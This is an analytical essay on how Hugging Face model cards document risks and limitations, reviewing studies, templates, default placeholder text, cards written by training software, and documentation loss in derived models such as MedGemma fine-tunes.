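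Every Eval Ever is a common format for recording who ran a test, on which model, with what settings, and what the metric means. Contributors can attach the model's individual answers. The collection contains around 229,000 results for more than 22,000 models on 2,200 benchmarks. A converter can turn these records into the hub's shorter entries, each with a badge that links back to the full record. It checks whether the model already has a score for that task, flags conflicts, and submits a batch only after a person approves it.

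The converter handles only four benchmarks (MMLU-Pro, GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and GSM8K), all of which test knowledge or reasoning. Every Eval Ever accepts results from any source, so a contributor can record a safety test there, but the converter will not add it to the model page.

The word "verified" may also confuse readers. On the hub, it means the test ran on Hugging Face's service. On EvalEval's site, a verified checkmark means an organisation submitted the data through its own account, so a developer's unchecked claims about its own model could receive one.

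The other project, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), combines information about the benchmark, the test run and the model into one record. It rates or flags reproducibility, completeness of documentation, provenance and risk, and whether scores are comparable. The format draws on a review of 52 papers and interviews with 10 people. It has separate views for researchers and other readers. The project has applied the format to 101,843 results for 5,816 models.

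The completeness signal is the most useful addition here. The hub displays only submitted scores, so readers of a model page cannot tell whether a developer never ran a test or ran it and disliked the result. With a tool that lists what is missing, readers at least know to ask. But the tool covers evaluation reporting, so it cannot replace a developer's statement of what the model is unfit for, and readers have to leave the model page to use it.

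### Evaluation results and risk documentation

Chakraborti and colleagues examined whether developers who test their models write more about risks. This might be expected, since testing is how developers would learn about those risks. The study used data from 15 June 2024, when the hub had 700,072 repositories. It left out repositories with restricted access and models that were not ready to use, and discarded placeholder text such as "More information needed".

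Of the remaining 456,545 models, 15.9% had some evaluation and 2.2%, or about 10,000, had some documentation of risks or limitations. About 0.1% had both of these and emissions data. Rao and colleagues, using a different method and data from a month later, found 9,668 cards that described actual risks. This close agreement is good evidence that roughly 10,000 models on the hub had risk documentation at the time.

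Chakraborti and colleagues limited their main analysis to the 7,092 models with a known size and openly available training data. (The abstract gives 7,902, but the text and the results table both have 7,092.) These models are unusually open, and 7.9% of them documented risks. The researchers used logistic regression to estimate how each characteristic relates to the odds of having risk documentation, holding the others constant.

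Models with an evaluation were much more likely to have risk documentation. The coefficient was 0.913, and

e^0.913 ≈ 2.49

so the odds were about 2.5 times as high. Chakraborti and colleagues describe this as 149.2% "more likely", but the figure refers to odds, not probabilities. Ignoring the other characteristics, it would correspond to roughly 6% of models without an evaluation and 14% of those with one. Even among developers who report test results, then, the great majority do not write about risks.

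It is also doubtful that evaluating a model causes developers to document its risks. Reporting carbon emissions was much more strongly associated with documenting risks, with odds nearly nine times as high, though measuring electricity use doesn't reveal a model's biases. A more natural explanation is that some developers are conscientious and fill in everything. Larger teams documented risks more often, while developers who had published many models did so less often. Models trained on medical, legal or financial data were no more likely than others to come with warnings, which is worrying if anyone uses them in those fields.

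The second analysis covered 789 of these models that had entered the first Open LLM Leaderboard. Each additional standard deviation of accuracy was associated with 53.4% lower odds of having risk documentation. From the group's average rate of 8.7%, that would be a drop to a little over 4%.

This is the best available evidence that competition on benchmarks reduces safety documentation, but it is fragile. Only about 69 of the 789 models (8.7%) had any risk documentation, and the regression had 24 predictors. That is about three positive cases per predictor, and statisticians often want around ten. With so few, estimates can shift a good deal when the analyst adds or removes a variable. The result passed the paper's strict threshold for significance (p = 0.001), so it may well be real, but I would not rely on the size of the effect.

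### What popular models have in common

Visitors can sort the hub's catalogue by downloads or likes. Hugging Face tells developers that visits and likes also move a model up its Trending list, which brings more visits. Nothing in its instructions suggests that a model with a good limitations section ranks higher, unless users reward it.

Wu and colleagues found that popular models have much longer cards. When they ranked models by downloads, the median card had 451 words in the popular group and 234 in the unpopular one. By likes, the medians were 483 and 240. They also trained a classifier to tell the groups apart. Given one popular and one unpopular model, it rated the popular one higher about 86% of the time for downloads and 85% for likes. Card length contributed more to its ratings than any other feature.

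Metadata was less closely tied to popularity than Hugging Face's advice might suggest. Models with many downloads were somewhat more likely to name a task and a library, probably because these fields help other software find and load a model. The differences were negligible when popularity was measured by likes. Declaring a licence, naming a dataset and reporting results in the header each had little association with popularity by either measure. Wu and colleagues collected their data the month Community Evals started, so their results don't measure whether the new benchmark scores attract users.

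These are associations, so the cause is uncertain. A long card may attract users, or a well-known laboratory may both attract users and employ people to write long cards. The classifier did noticeably worse when Wu and colleagues trained it on one type of developer and tested it on another, so the features associated with popularity may differ between companies and hobbyists.

### Whether visible rewards crowd out safety text

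Developers have limited time and may spend it on whatever the hub displays and ranks. Chakraborti and colleagues think a narrow focus on performance can lead developers to do this, and recommend that leaderboards cover more than accuracy.

The paper's own data give several reasons for doubt. Models submitted to the leaderboard had risk documentation slightly more often than the larger group of 7,092 models, and far more often than usable models in general. Some developers submitted the same model repeatedly, which the paper treats as a possible sign of competitiveness. Those models were, if anything, more likely to have risk documentation, though the difference was not statistically significant.

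Of the usable models, 84% had no evaluation either, so benchmark scores cannot have displaced safety text on those pages. Individuals uploaded 88% of the models, and most of these uploaders probably wrote little documentation of any kind. The problem with the hub's rewards seems to be much more that they fail to encourage safety text than that they discourage it.

The hub's influence over developers is also limited because, according to Hugging Face, most users discover models through social media, chat channels and newsletters. A developer who wants attention may do better with an impressive chart on social media than with perfect metadata, and changing the hub's filters would not alter that.

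Hugging Face could easily start rewarding safety text directly, but it would be hard to do well. Its ethics team has already built a tool that scans cards to see whether developers have filled in particular sections, and Chakraborti and colleagues used it for their counts. The hub could turn the tool's output into a badge or a search filter. That would give developers a reason to fill in the safety section, but many would write whatever satisfied the scanner. A verified score on a registered safety benchmark would be harder to fake, though under the current rules a developer who disliked the score could close the pull request and remove the score.

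## Templates and suggested wording

Hugging Face has tried to make safety sections easier to write by giving developers an outline and sometimes the wording. In December 2022 it released its *Model Card Guidebook*, written by Ezi Ozoani, Marissa Gerchick and Margaret Mitchell, who was the lead author of the original model card paper. Hugging Face released an updated template, an annotated version that explains how to complete it, a web tool for people who don't program, a user study, and a review of other documentation tools. According to the edit history of Hugging Face's *Model_Cards_Writing_Tool* (2022), the first version of the tool went live on 3 October.

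### What is in the template

In Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template*, three roles share the work. The "developer" writes the code and runs the training. The "project organizer" understands the model's overall scope and serves as the contact person for the card. The "sociotechnic" is someone skilled at analysing how technology and society interact, such as a lawyer, ethicist, sociologist or rights advocate. The current version has these sections on safety:

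| Section | What it should contain | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Use | Uses of the model as it stands | Project organizer |
| Downstream Use (optional) | Uses after fine-tuning or inside a larger application | Project organizer |
| Out-of-Scope Use | Foreseeable misuse, and what users ought not to do | Project organizer, with help from the sociotechnic |
| Bias, Risks, and Limitations | Known or foreseeable problems | Sociotechnic for bias and risks; developer helps with limitations |
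| Recommendations | What to do about those problems | No role named |
| Societal Impact Assessment (optional) | Tests for harms such as violence, loss of privacy, danger to children or sexual imagery made without consent | No role named |

Hugging Face defines a bias as a stereotype or uneven performance across groups, a risk as a social problem the model might cause, and a limitation as a likely way for the model to fail. If the film-review classifier often mistook sarcasm for praise, that would be a limitation. If it rated reviews in one dialect as more hostile than equivalent reviews in another, that would be a bias.

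This outline suits a laboratory with several departments. Hugging Face says that one person can have more than one role, but individuals upload most of the hub's models, and few of them will have an ethicist to consult. The section that calls for safety tests is optional. Hugging Face acknowledges that developers mostly use the evaluation part to report overall benchmark scores, although it would prefer results broken down by group.

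The template is a text file with a variable for each field. Developers can fill these variables through software, as Hugging Face's *Repository Cards* explains. The card template for LeRobot, Hugging Face's robotics library, contains this line:

```
{{ license | default("[More Information Needed]", true) }}
```

The card shows the name of the licence if the developer supplies one, and "[More Information Needed]" if not. In the general template, the same placeholder appears under the heading "Bias, Risks, and Limitations" when the developer supplies no risk statement. Rao and colleagues found this untouched default text on tens of thousands of cards.

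The placeholder is now common enough to affect word counts across the whole hub. In *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026) counted the words in 1,576,152 cards that they downloaded in December 2025, excluding formatting and words such as "the". The two most frequent words were "information" and "needed". "Optional", which appears in many of the template's headings, was fourth. Bajcsy and Keyrouz do not connect this with the template, but it is hard to think of another explanation for the top two words.

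Their processing seems to contain an error. Their results list "base", "number" and "available" among the words that never occur in any of these cards, which cannot be right on a site full of base models. The exact ranking is therefore doubtful, though such an error is unlikely to have pushed "needed" to the top.

### The user study

Hugging Face based the outline on sections that recurred in about 100 of the most downloaded models with cards, and on the card for BLOOM, a large open language model. It then asked eight people about the outline. Hugging Face's *User Studies* lists them as a lawyer working on technology and regulation, two machine learning engineers, a developer advocate, an executive assistant, a monetization lead, a policy manager who was also an AI researcher, and a research intern. They may all have been Hugging Face staff, because the guidebook describes this as a study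 of model card usage "at Hugging Face".

Participants commented on three model card designs and ranked the sections in the order they would read them and the order they would write them. Bias, risks and limitations came second in both rankings. Participants agreed that the sections on uses and on limitations and risks were the hardest to write.

The second-place rankings mean less than they appear to, because respondents mostly kept to the order in which the survey listed the sections. The finding about difficulty is more credible, because if respondents had followed that order again, a section near the top of the list would have ranked among the easiest. The finding also makes sense, since a developer can copy a model's architecture from a configuration file but has to test the model, or at least think about it, to say where it fails.

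Hugging Face's *Appendix* includes comments from eight people, who cannot represent the hub's users but are still useful to hear from. One complained of empty cards and missing licences. Another, asked what they disliked about model cards, answered "writing them lol", and a third said that good cards take a long time to create.

### Default bias and risk text

Hugging Face responded to this difficulty by offering developers suggested wording to start from. The writing tool has a form page for each part of the card, including one for limits and risks. To prepare text for that page, Hugging Face collected the subsections on limitations and bias from all the cards on the hub, but found few subsections on risks. It grouped the text by type of model and picked wording that developers used often and that came from models with many downloads. The tool then suggested this wording to anyone writing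 a card for the same type of model, and general wording to anyone who had not specified a type.

Hugging Face hoped the suggestions would help people who had never written a model card and encourage experienced writers to add more. It says the prompted text increased the number of cards, but gives no figures. It also used the templates to generate cards for the 200 most downloaded models. For some of this work, it asked developers' permission. In *Building out the model card*, for example, Marissa and Ezi offered to propose additions to a popular model's card.

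The method of selection is questionable because text appears on many cards for popular models when people like to copy it, which doesn't show that it is accurate. The text also becomes more common once the tool offers it as a default.

Hugging Face's *Model_Cards_Writing_Tool* may have had few direct users. Nearly three years after its launch, it had 116 likes, and most of its files had not changed since 2022. Likes are a poor measure of use, but 116 is very few on a hub with millions of models. The template has probably reached far more developers through other software.

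### A standard passage on a translation model

The University of Helsinki's *opus mt zh en* translates Chinese into English. Under "Risks, Limitations and Biases", its card warns readers in bold type that the section contains disturbing and offensive content. It continues:

> Significant research has explored bias and fairness issues with language models

Two citations and a link to details of the dataset follow, with no disturbing content. The warning would make sense on a card that printed examples of offensive output, but here someone seems to have kept it without the examples.

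The same passage appears in Helsinki-NLP's *Model Card* (a proposed edit for an English-to-German model) and on another user's copy of the Chinese-to-English model. The quoted sentence is true of every language model, so it doesn't help readers choose between them.

At least one person noticed the problem at the time. When a contributor proposed additions to a translation model's card as part of the effort to standardise cards at Hugging Face, a commenter replied that the proposed warning was too harsh for a translation model and could scare users away for no reason. The commenter wrote that if the card was to have such a warning, it should also have examples of the behaviour.

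A model-specific version would have to report something that somebody tried. Chinese sentences often leave out the pronoun, for instance, while an English translation usually needs one. The developer could translate some sentences about doctors and nurses and count how often the model writes "he" or "she". The card might then read as follows (the figures are invented):

> We used the model to translate 200 Chinese sentences about doctors and nurses, none of which had a pronoun. The model used "he" for 91% of the doctors and "she" for 84% of the nurses. We recommend checking pronouns by hand. We have not tested the model on medical or legal documents.

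This is shorter than many default passages, and a user can act on it. But producing it would take the developer at least a few hours, while accepting the default takes a few seconds.

Default text has some advantages. Models of the same type share many weaknesses, so a warning written for one translation model may well suit another. It may also alert a novice to a problem they would otherwise have missed. A default that named the pronoun problem and told developers to test for it would be much better than the passage above.

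The main objection to default text is that readers cannot tell it from a considered statement. A placeholder shows that the developer has not answered, while a default paragraph with citations looks as though somebody has examined the model. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers who could not determine the risks to say so, and default text makes it easy to skip that admission. It also raises the share of sections that are filled in without adding information about the model.

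Automatically generated text can be specific to a model. In *Add "Bias, Risks, and Limitations" section to model card*, the automated account giskard-bot proposed a section that it had generated from a scan of the model. It warned the owner that some findings might be false positives, which the owner can check.

### Prompts in the developer's editor

Another approach is to tell developers what a section should cover and let them write it themselves. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) argued that model documentation was generally an afterthought and that encouragement to write it should begin while the developer is still building the model. They built DocML, an extension for JupyterLab, which data scientists use to write and run code in notebooks.

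DocML shows the sections of a model card in a panel beside the code. Users can hover over a heading to see a short description of what belongs there, and links lead to good examples. Users can also link a section to the code it describes. If any sections are empty when users export the card, the extension suggests adding content first.

Bhat and colleagues tested DocML on 16 people, all of whom had previously shared at least one model. They randomly assigned eight to work with DocML and eight to work in the ordinary notebook. Before starting, both groups learned about the model card proposal, and the DocML group also watched a tutorial. Each participant received a notebook and an incomplete card that contradicted it in three places. They then had two tasks of about 20 minutes each:

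1. Choose between two models in the notebook and complete the card for the chosen one.
2. Build a new model on the same data with different input features, and update the documentation.

Participants without DocML wrote mostly about performance and how they had tested the model, and none wrote about ethics. In the DocML group, three people added material on ethical considerations, and three on the training procedure and data. All but two of the group read the descriptions, especially those for factors, fairness, and caveats and recommendations.

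The three wrote about ethical issues specific to the model. They noted that it used sensitive features such as race and ethnicity, and one discussed how it could affect two groups. Default text could not have included these points, because they depend on which features the developer chose.

The sample is very small, however. If DocML had no effect and three of the 16 were going to write about ethics anyway, the chance that all three would be in the DocML group is

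8/16 × 7/15 × 6/14 = 0.1

or one in ten, which is suggestive at best. One of the three also had a technical problem and could not open DocML until the end of the second task. That person had presumably seen the tutorial, which may have been prompt enough, but it is hard to credit the tool itself.

DocML did not make the cards more accurate. Each card had three contradictions, so each group had 24 chances to fix one. By my count from the published results, the group without DocML fixed ten and the DocML group fixed nine. The prompts seem to have changed what people wrote about without making them better at checking the existing text.

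Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory is a poor place to test such prompting, because they had just reminded every participant about model cards. That reminder makes the other group's result more interesting, because eight experienced people had just learned what a model card should contain, yet none of them wrote anything about ethics when they had a deadline. On the other hand, participants who know that researchers are recording them are likely to take prompts more seriously than someone uploading a model outside a study.

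### Cards before and after the 2022 release

The hub's edit histories show what model cards contained at different times. *Model Card Analysis on the Hugging Face Hub* (Schölzel, 2024) collected the histories up to 30 September 2023 for all repositories that had at least three likes by November 2023. The analysis excludes one user who had uploaded a huge number of compressed language models.

Schölzel counted a card as having a risk section if any heading contained "risk", "bias", "limitation", "safety" or "ethic". The share of cards with such a section rose from 10% to between 15% and 20% over about three years. Cards also became longer from around mid-2023. But the share of repositories that named a training dataset in their metadata fell from about 40% in 2021 and 2022 to 30%, and only 2–3% mentioned emissions.

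Schölzel suggests that the new template and writing tool "may (or may not)" explain the longer cards. There are several reasons to be cautious about giving them credit:

- The rise in risk headings took place over three years, and the data end only nine months after the release.
- Hugging Face's template supplies a heading with the words "bias", "risks" and "limitations" in it. A developer who uploaded it untouched would therefore count as having added a risk section. The unfilled outline also makes a card longer.
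- The models changed. Activity on the hub increased sharply from autumn 2022, around the time that the image generator Stable Diffusion and then ChatGPT came out. Newcomers may have documented their models differently with or without a template.
- Older models had more time to collect three likes, so the older and newer models in the sample are not equally popular for their age.

The point about headings is the most serious, because it means the measure could rise without anyone writing about a risk.

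Across the whole hub, however, the share of cards with a risk-related section fell between October 2022, two months before the template's release, and July 2024, according to counts by Rao and colleagues. This does not prove the template failed, since large numbers of cards generated by training software were added over the same period. But it is difficult to argue that the template generally improved risk documentation when a smaller share of cards had even the heading.

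### Likes and risk sections

Schölzel also examined whether developers gain anything from disclosing more, using 567,147 observations. In simplified form, the regression was

likes = b × (risk section) + controls + repository effect + week effect

The repository effect compares each model with itself at other times, so a developer's constant fame cannot distort the result. The week effect removes growth in likes that all models share. The analysis also controls for the number of commits and whether the text came from Hugging Face's staff.

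A risk section was associated with about 20 more likes, and emissions information with about 21. Longer text was also associated with more likes, and all three results were statistically significant. Schölzel warns against reading them as causal, so they don't show that developers would benefit from writing about risks. A model may become popular first, and its developer may then add information because new users ask for it.

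Likes also tend to accumulate over time, and a risk section usually stays once somebody has added it. The week effect removes only the average growth, so a model that is growing faster than average will have more likes in later weeks than the regression predicts. If these models' cards also get extra attention, the coefficient will be positive even if no user reads the risk section. Hugging Face's decision to generate cards for the 200 most downloaded models would contribute to this pattern. The control for staff text addresses some of the problem, but it cannot account for developers who expand a card because their model has become popular.

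The estimate for risk sections also comes only from repositories where a developer added or removed one, and these are unusual because Schölzel found that developers rarely update their cards after finishing them. Each disclosure feature has a separate regression, so the 20 likes may be partly due to whatever else the developer added at the same time.

The regression also does not measure the template's effect, because it does not account for whether a developer used the template. Schölzel proposes treating the template's December 2022 release as a natural experiment on small developers. People seldom revise old cards, so it would be most useful to compare new models from just before and just after the release. Researchers would have to exclude placeholders and default passages, then count what remained. No published study seems to have done this. Hugging Face could get a clearer answer by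 randomly assigning new uploaders a blank page, default text or a set of questions.

### More recent evidence

Later studies are snapshots and help only a little. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) puts the median length of a card at about 238 words, so long cards did not become normal, whatever made liked models' cards longer in 2023. The average was 436 words, but a few enormous files inflated it, the largest equivalent to 2.8 million words. Bajcsy and Keyrouz found files in their own collection where developers had apparently uploaded the model's parameters instead of its documentation.

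Bajcsy and Keyrouz also tested whether cards that resemble a standard template belong to more popular models. They measured resemblance by counting the words each card shared with a draft template from an AI consortium run by NIST. Among models with moderate numbers of downloads, the rankings by resemblance and by popularity were weakly correlated, at 0.33. Among the most popular models, the correlation was about zero. Longer cards share more words with almost any document, so even the weak correlation may mostly reflect length.

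Wu and colleagues looked more directly at safety text, but they read only 18 cards, all from popular models. A keyword check found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them. They did not run the same check on unpopular models, so it is unclear whether popular models are more likely to have such sections. They suggest that future work measure these sections separately.

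## Cards written by training software and the loss of text in derived models

Many developers never pick a template, because the software that trains their model drafts a card and uploads it with the files. These drafts are mostly accurate about the training run, but they contain nothing about intended use or possible harm unless the developer adds it. This omission matters most for derived models, because their developers often rely on this software and start from a base model with a much fuller card.

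### How the Trainer drafts a card

The Trainer, the part of Hugging Face's transformers library that runs training, can also upload the finished model with one extra setting and a short command. According to Hugging Face's developer guide *Sharing*, the upload automatically adds training settings and results to the model's card. Hugging Face's manual page *Trainer* describes this card as "a draft".

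Suppose the developer of the film-review classifier trains Zephyr on reviews from a CSV file, a plain table on their own computer. In a 4.x release of transformers, code from Hugging Face puts the card together like this:

1. It takes the new model's name from the folder in which the developer saves it.
2. It takes the base model's name from the configuration that came with Zephyr.
3. If the developer has not specified a licence, it looks up Zephyr on the hub and copies the licence tag.
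4. It infers the task from the type of model.
5. It looks for the name of the dataset. A CSV file has no name that the hub would recognise, so the card gets the words "an unknown dataset".
6. It adds the training settings, the loss (a measure of the model's error), any other scores, and the versions of the software.

None of this information concerns who will use the model or what could go wrong, so the code inserts a placeholder there. The card would look roughly like this (shortened, with invented figures):

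```markdown
This model is a fine-tuned version of HuggingFaceH4/zephyr-7b-beta
on an unknown dataset.

- Loss: 0.2104
- Accuracy: 0.9410

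## Intended uses & limitations

More information needed

### Training hyperparameters

- learning_rate: 2e-05
```

A comment at the top of the card advises the developer to "proofread and complete" it. The hub does not display the comment, so visitors see it only if they open the source file.

Developers can give the Trainer a language, a licence, tags, a task and dataset names to put in the card. They cannot give it intended uses or limitations, so they have to add those to the card by hand. An older part of the library had a field, empty by default, for each of the nine sections that Mitchell and colleagues proposed. Hugging Face marked that part for removal in version 5.

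Developers who upload a transformers model without the Trainer may get a card with even less information. The software can generate the entire template, with placeholders for everything from the developer's name to the risks. Many owners whose cards still have the default risk text may therefore never have seen the request for information.

### TRL and Unsloth

Developers use TRL, another Hugging Face library, to fine-tune language models. Unsloth is a separate tool that speeds up fine-tuning. The table below compares the Trainer's draft with a TRL card (evalstate's *Model Card for sft-demo-model*) and an Unsloth card (yloa's *lora_model_4*).

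| | Trainer | TRL | Unsloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Named, if the software can identify it | Named | Named, but as Unsloth's own copy |
| Dataset | Named, if the software can identify it | Missing | Missing |
| Settings and scores | Listed | Missing | Missing |
| Licence | Copied from the base model | Placeholder | Apache 2.0 |
| Intended uses and limitations | Heading with a placeholder | No heading | No heading |

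The TRL card has the metadata line `licence: license`. The hub's field uses the American spelling, `license`, so the line probably has no effect, and its value is only a placeholder. The same line appears in talha970's *Model Card for function-gemma*, which comes from a much later version of TRL.

TRL can also produce the card before the model is finished. The saved version of janetsw's *Model Card for fitz* has the message "Training in progress, epoch 1" (an epoch is one pass through the training data), so nobody could have tested the finished model when that version was saved.

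Researchers who count headings would record a limitations section in the Trainer's card but not in the TRL card, although the two are equally uninformative about limitations. If more developers switch to TRL, the fill rate will fall even if nobody writes less about limitations. But a developer who opens the Trainer's card can at least see from the empty heading that something is missing.

Other companies' software also creates cards by default. Developers who use Tinker, a training service from the AI company Thinking Machines, can upload a model with one command, which creates a card unless they add the option `--no-model-card`.

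### Why carbon figures are easier to automate

Automation has greatly raised the fill rate of at least one section. In the October 2022 snapshot, Liang and colleagues found 639 cards with a section on environmental impact. In 542 of these (84.8%), the text matched what AutoNLP or AutoTrain inserts. Both are Hugging Face tools that train models for people who would rather not write the code. AutoNLP accounted for 374 of the sections and AutoTrain for 168. Without them, the fill rate would have been

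(639 − 542) ÷ 32,111 ≈ 0.3%

instead of 2.0%, assuming that none of those developers would have written the section themselves.

Liang and colleagues welcomed this because the figures could make developers more aware of emissions and influence their decisions during training. They did not test whether developers read the figures. The gain lasts only as long as people use such tools. The 639 sections covered about 0.85% of all models on the hub in 2022, and Chakraborti and colleagues found emissions data for 0.7% of usable models in 2024, so the practice does not seem to have spread.

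Software can report emissions because they follow from a few numbers that it can record or look up. One Helsinki-NLP card contains little except such a calculation. It lists two NVIDIA V100 chips, 403 hours, a factor of 1.16 for the data centre's overheads such as cooling, and 200 grams of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour for the local electricity. The card does not list the power of each chip, but its totals work out if that was 0.3 kilowatts:

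2 × 0.3 kW × 403 h × 1.16 ≈ 280.5 kWh

280.5 kWh × 0.2 kg/kWh ≈ 56.1 kg of CO₂

Even this figure may be wrong. The card labels the 403 hours as `gpu_hours`, which normally means the total for both chips. In that case, the calculation counts the second chip twice, and the correct figure is about 28 kg. But a reader can find the problem by checking the arithmetic.

Limitations are harder for training software to document because they depend on situations that may never come up in training. To discover that a film-review classifier mistakes sarcasm for praise, someone has to think of sarcasm, collect sarcastic reviews and check the model's answers. The problem would not appear in the training log, and the accuracy score could be excellent if most of the test reviews were sincere.

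Training software could still supply some of the safety information in a card. The Trainer already accepts several evaluation datasets. A library for chat models could include a standard set of harmful requests, test the model on them before and after fine-tuning, and put both sets of results in the card. The test would cover only the harms its designers had thought of, and the developer would still have to say what the model is for.

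### Documentation across model families

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, by Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg, is the largest study of how documentation changes between models and their derivatives. It covers metadata for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and the text of about 1.25 million cards. They used the base model field to link each derived model (the "child") to the model it came from (the "parent"), and built family trees from these links. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants in a tree of five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, and only two of those had children of their own. Some families were nearly 40 generations deep.

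Laufer and colleagues found that almost every model with a parent or child had a card, though some cards were only a few characters long. Models with no recorded relatives were much more likely to lack one. A child's card was roughly half as long as its parent's, a difference of about 5,000 characters.

These figures imply an average of about 10,000 characters for parents and 5,000 for children. The average for all cards on the hub was 3,576, so even the derived models' cards are longer than average, and their parents' cards are unusually long. The parents' average is high partly because the comparison is between pairs. A base model with 500 children apparently counts 500 times, and models that popular often come from companies with the staff to write long cards.

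Laufer and colleagues did not measure how much of the lost text concerned safety. Some of it was probably benchmark tables and installation instructions, which a derived model's card may not need.

About 30% of derived models had cards with the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". The phrases appeared on cards for fine-tunes and adapters but not for merges or compressed copies, which suggests they came from training libraries. The true share of software-written cards is probably higher, because the TRL and Unsloth cards described above contain neither phrase.

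Laufer and colleagues also found that two fine-tunes of the same model were, on average, more similar to each other than to their parent, in both metadata and card text. If developers made random, independent changes, each fine-tune should be closer to the parent, so the researchers concluded that fine-tunes tend to change in the same direction. In documentation, much of this shared change is probably due to the software, since two developers who use TRL will get almost identical cards whatever their models do. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that automatically generated documentation can affect their data.

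### Changes of licence

Laufer and colleagues also found that derived models had a different licence from their parents in 15% of the 320,065 parent–child pairs they examined, or about 48,000. They arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the direction of the changes, and 84% of changes followed that order. Fitting the order to the data made some agreement inevitable, but the pattern is still strong.

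Licences for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models were mostly near the start, as were several OpenRAIL licences, which restrict how people may use a model. Apache 2.0 and most Creative Commons licences came later. Exceptions included one OpenRAIL licence and one non-commercial Creative Commons licence, which were among the last eight.

Models derived from Gemma that had a different licence were most often labelled Apache 2.0 or MIT. Gemma's terms prohibit certain uses, including generating pornography, and require anyone who distributes a derived model to include a copy of the terms. Apache 2.0 and MIT do not prohibit particular uses. A developer probably cannot cancel Google's terms by changing the licence label, but someone who sees only "Apache 2.0" has no reason to look for a list of prohibited uses.

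Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement. Software defaults may also explain part of the pattern. For instance, yloa's model derives from a Google medical model with its own terms of use, but its card gives the licence as Apache 2.0. The rest of the card is standard Unsloth text, so the licence may well be standard text too.

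The Trainer's default counters the drift by copying the parent's licence tag. It copies only that tag, so if the parent has a custom licence, the new card would presumably have the value `other` without the licence's name or a link to its terms.

### From MedGemma to its derivatives

The parent of yloa's model is MedGemma, a family of medical models that Google built from Gemma 3. One version, *medgemma-4b-it*, has a long card. Users must accept Google's terms for health AI models before downloading it. The card describes tests for child safety, harmful content, bias and stereotyping, and general medical harms. Google ran some of these tests separately from the development team and kept the prompts from that team so that it could not train the model to pass. The card reports very few violations but notes that most of the prompts were in English. Its summary of results omits only general medical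 harms, the category that matters most for a medical model.

On its developer site, Google adds that MedGemma "isn't yet clinical-grade" and will probably need further fine-tuning.

The hub lists 505 fine-tunes of this model. One, documented in smokxy's *Model Card for medgemma-4b-it-sft-lora-prescription-extraction*, is for extracting information from prescriptions. The card is a standard TRL draft that links to Google's model, names the training method and lists software versions. The example prompt is a question about whether the model would rather travel to the past or the future in a time machine. The card does not explain which kinds of prescription the model can handle or how often it gets a dose wrong.

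For a compressed copy, warshanks's *medgemma-4b-it-4bit* is a useful comparison. This card comes from a conversion tool and has kept much more of Google's metadata:

| | Google's original | smokxy's fine-tune | warshanks's compressed copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety test results | Four categories described | None | None |
| Terms of use | Named and linked | Not in the text | Named and linked |
| Access notice | Users must accept terms | None in the text | Wording kept in the metadata |
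| Purpose | Described at length | Only in the model's name | Medical tags |
| Link to Google's card | – | Yes | Yes, but the metadata names another version |

Neither derived card kept any of the safety results, but the compressed copy kept the licence because it was in the metadata. Copying the metadata also seems to have introduced an error. The source model is `medgemma-4b-it` in the text, but the base model field contains `medgemma-4b-pt`, an earlier version without instruction training. This is probably because `pt` is the parent of `it` and the tool copied the original's metadata without updating that field.

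Other developers have kept more of the original text. The card for *medgemma-4b-pt GGUF Models*, a set of compressed copies, reproduces Google's card below its own instructions. In *medgemma-4b-figcaption-lora*, akmaier writes that the adapters are for research and evaluation only and "Not for clinical use". That warning is more useful to a hospital than anything in smokxy's card. Access to the adapters is also gated because of Google's terms.

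### Whether a link to the base model is enough

Developers of derived models could reply that they don't need to repeat the original card if they link to it. This is partly right, because when Google corrects its card, everyone who follows the link sees the correction, whereas a pasted copy stays out of date. A link is also fairly adequate for a compressed version of a model, which should behave much like the original, although compression can change a model's behaviour too.

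It is less adequate for a fine-tune, because fine-tuning is meant to change what the model does. Google's own MedGemma card sensibly refers readers to the Gemma 3 card for the architecture, which did not change, but reports new safety tests. Its results also show that fine-tuning can make a model worse at something related to its purpose. MedGemma 4B outscored Gemma 3 on nearly all the medical benchmarks, but on questions about patient records it scored 67.6 to Gemma 3's 70.9. smokxy trained MedGemma again, on a task that also involves reading medical documents, so Google's results may no longer hold.

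Further training can also weaken a model's safeguards, including its refusals of harmful requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* found that leading developers rarely report how well their models' safeguards resist this. A reader who follows the link to the base model will therefore usually learn how the original behaved, but not whether that behaviour is likely to persist after fine-tuning.

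The link may also be missing or unhelpful:

- Frackin's *Model Card for MyGemmaNPC* describes the model as a "fine-tuned version of None".
- The Trainer card for *test_trainer* has a link with no model name in it, and gives the training data as "the None dataset".
- If a developer downloads a base model to a folder and fine-tunes it from there, the 4.x version of the Trainer does not record the base model. Unless the developer names it, the card will state that the model was "trained from scratch", which is false.
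- yloa's card links to Unsloth's compressed copy of MedGemma, so readers have to go through another page to reach Google's.

The first three of these faults can prevent both the hub and readers from identifying the relationship. Laufer and colleagues could count only the relationships that developers or their software had recorded, so the number of derived models without a recorded link is unknown.

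Training libraries could carry over more of the original card. The Trainer already contacts the hub to copy the base model's licence. It could fetch the section on limitations at the same time and add a note that nobody has checked whether it applies to the new model. The limitations would be harder to find, because they could be under almost any heading, while the licence is in a fixed metadata field.

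## Cards drafted by language models

Training libraries can copy metadata but cannot extract warnings from free text or research papers, so researchers have tried using language models to write cards. The drafts are now mostly accurate about what developers have published but weaker on risks, partly because developers publish so little about risks.

### From the paper to a draft

Most of these systems work in roughly the same way:

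1. They collect the model's research paper, its code, and the text files in its repositories.
2. They split long documents into passages.
3. For each question that the card should answer, such as what biases the model has, they retrieve the passages most likely to help.
4. A language model writes an answer from those passages.
5. Another model, or a person, checks the answer against the sources.

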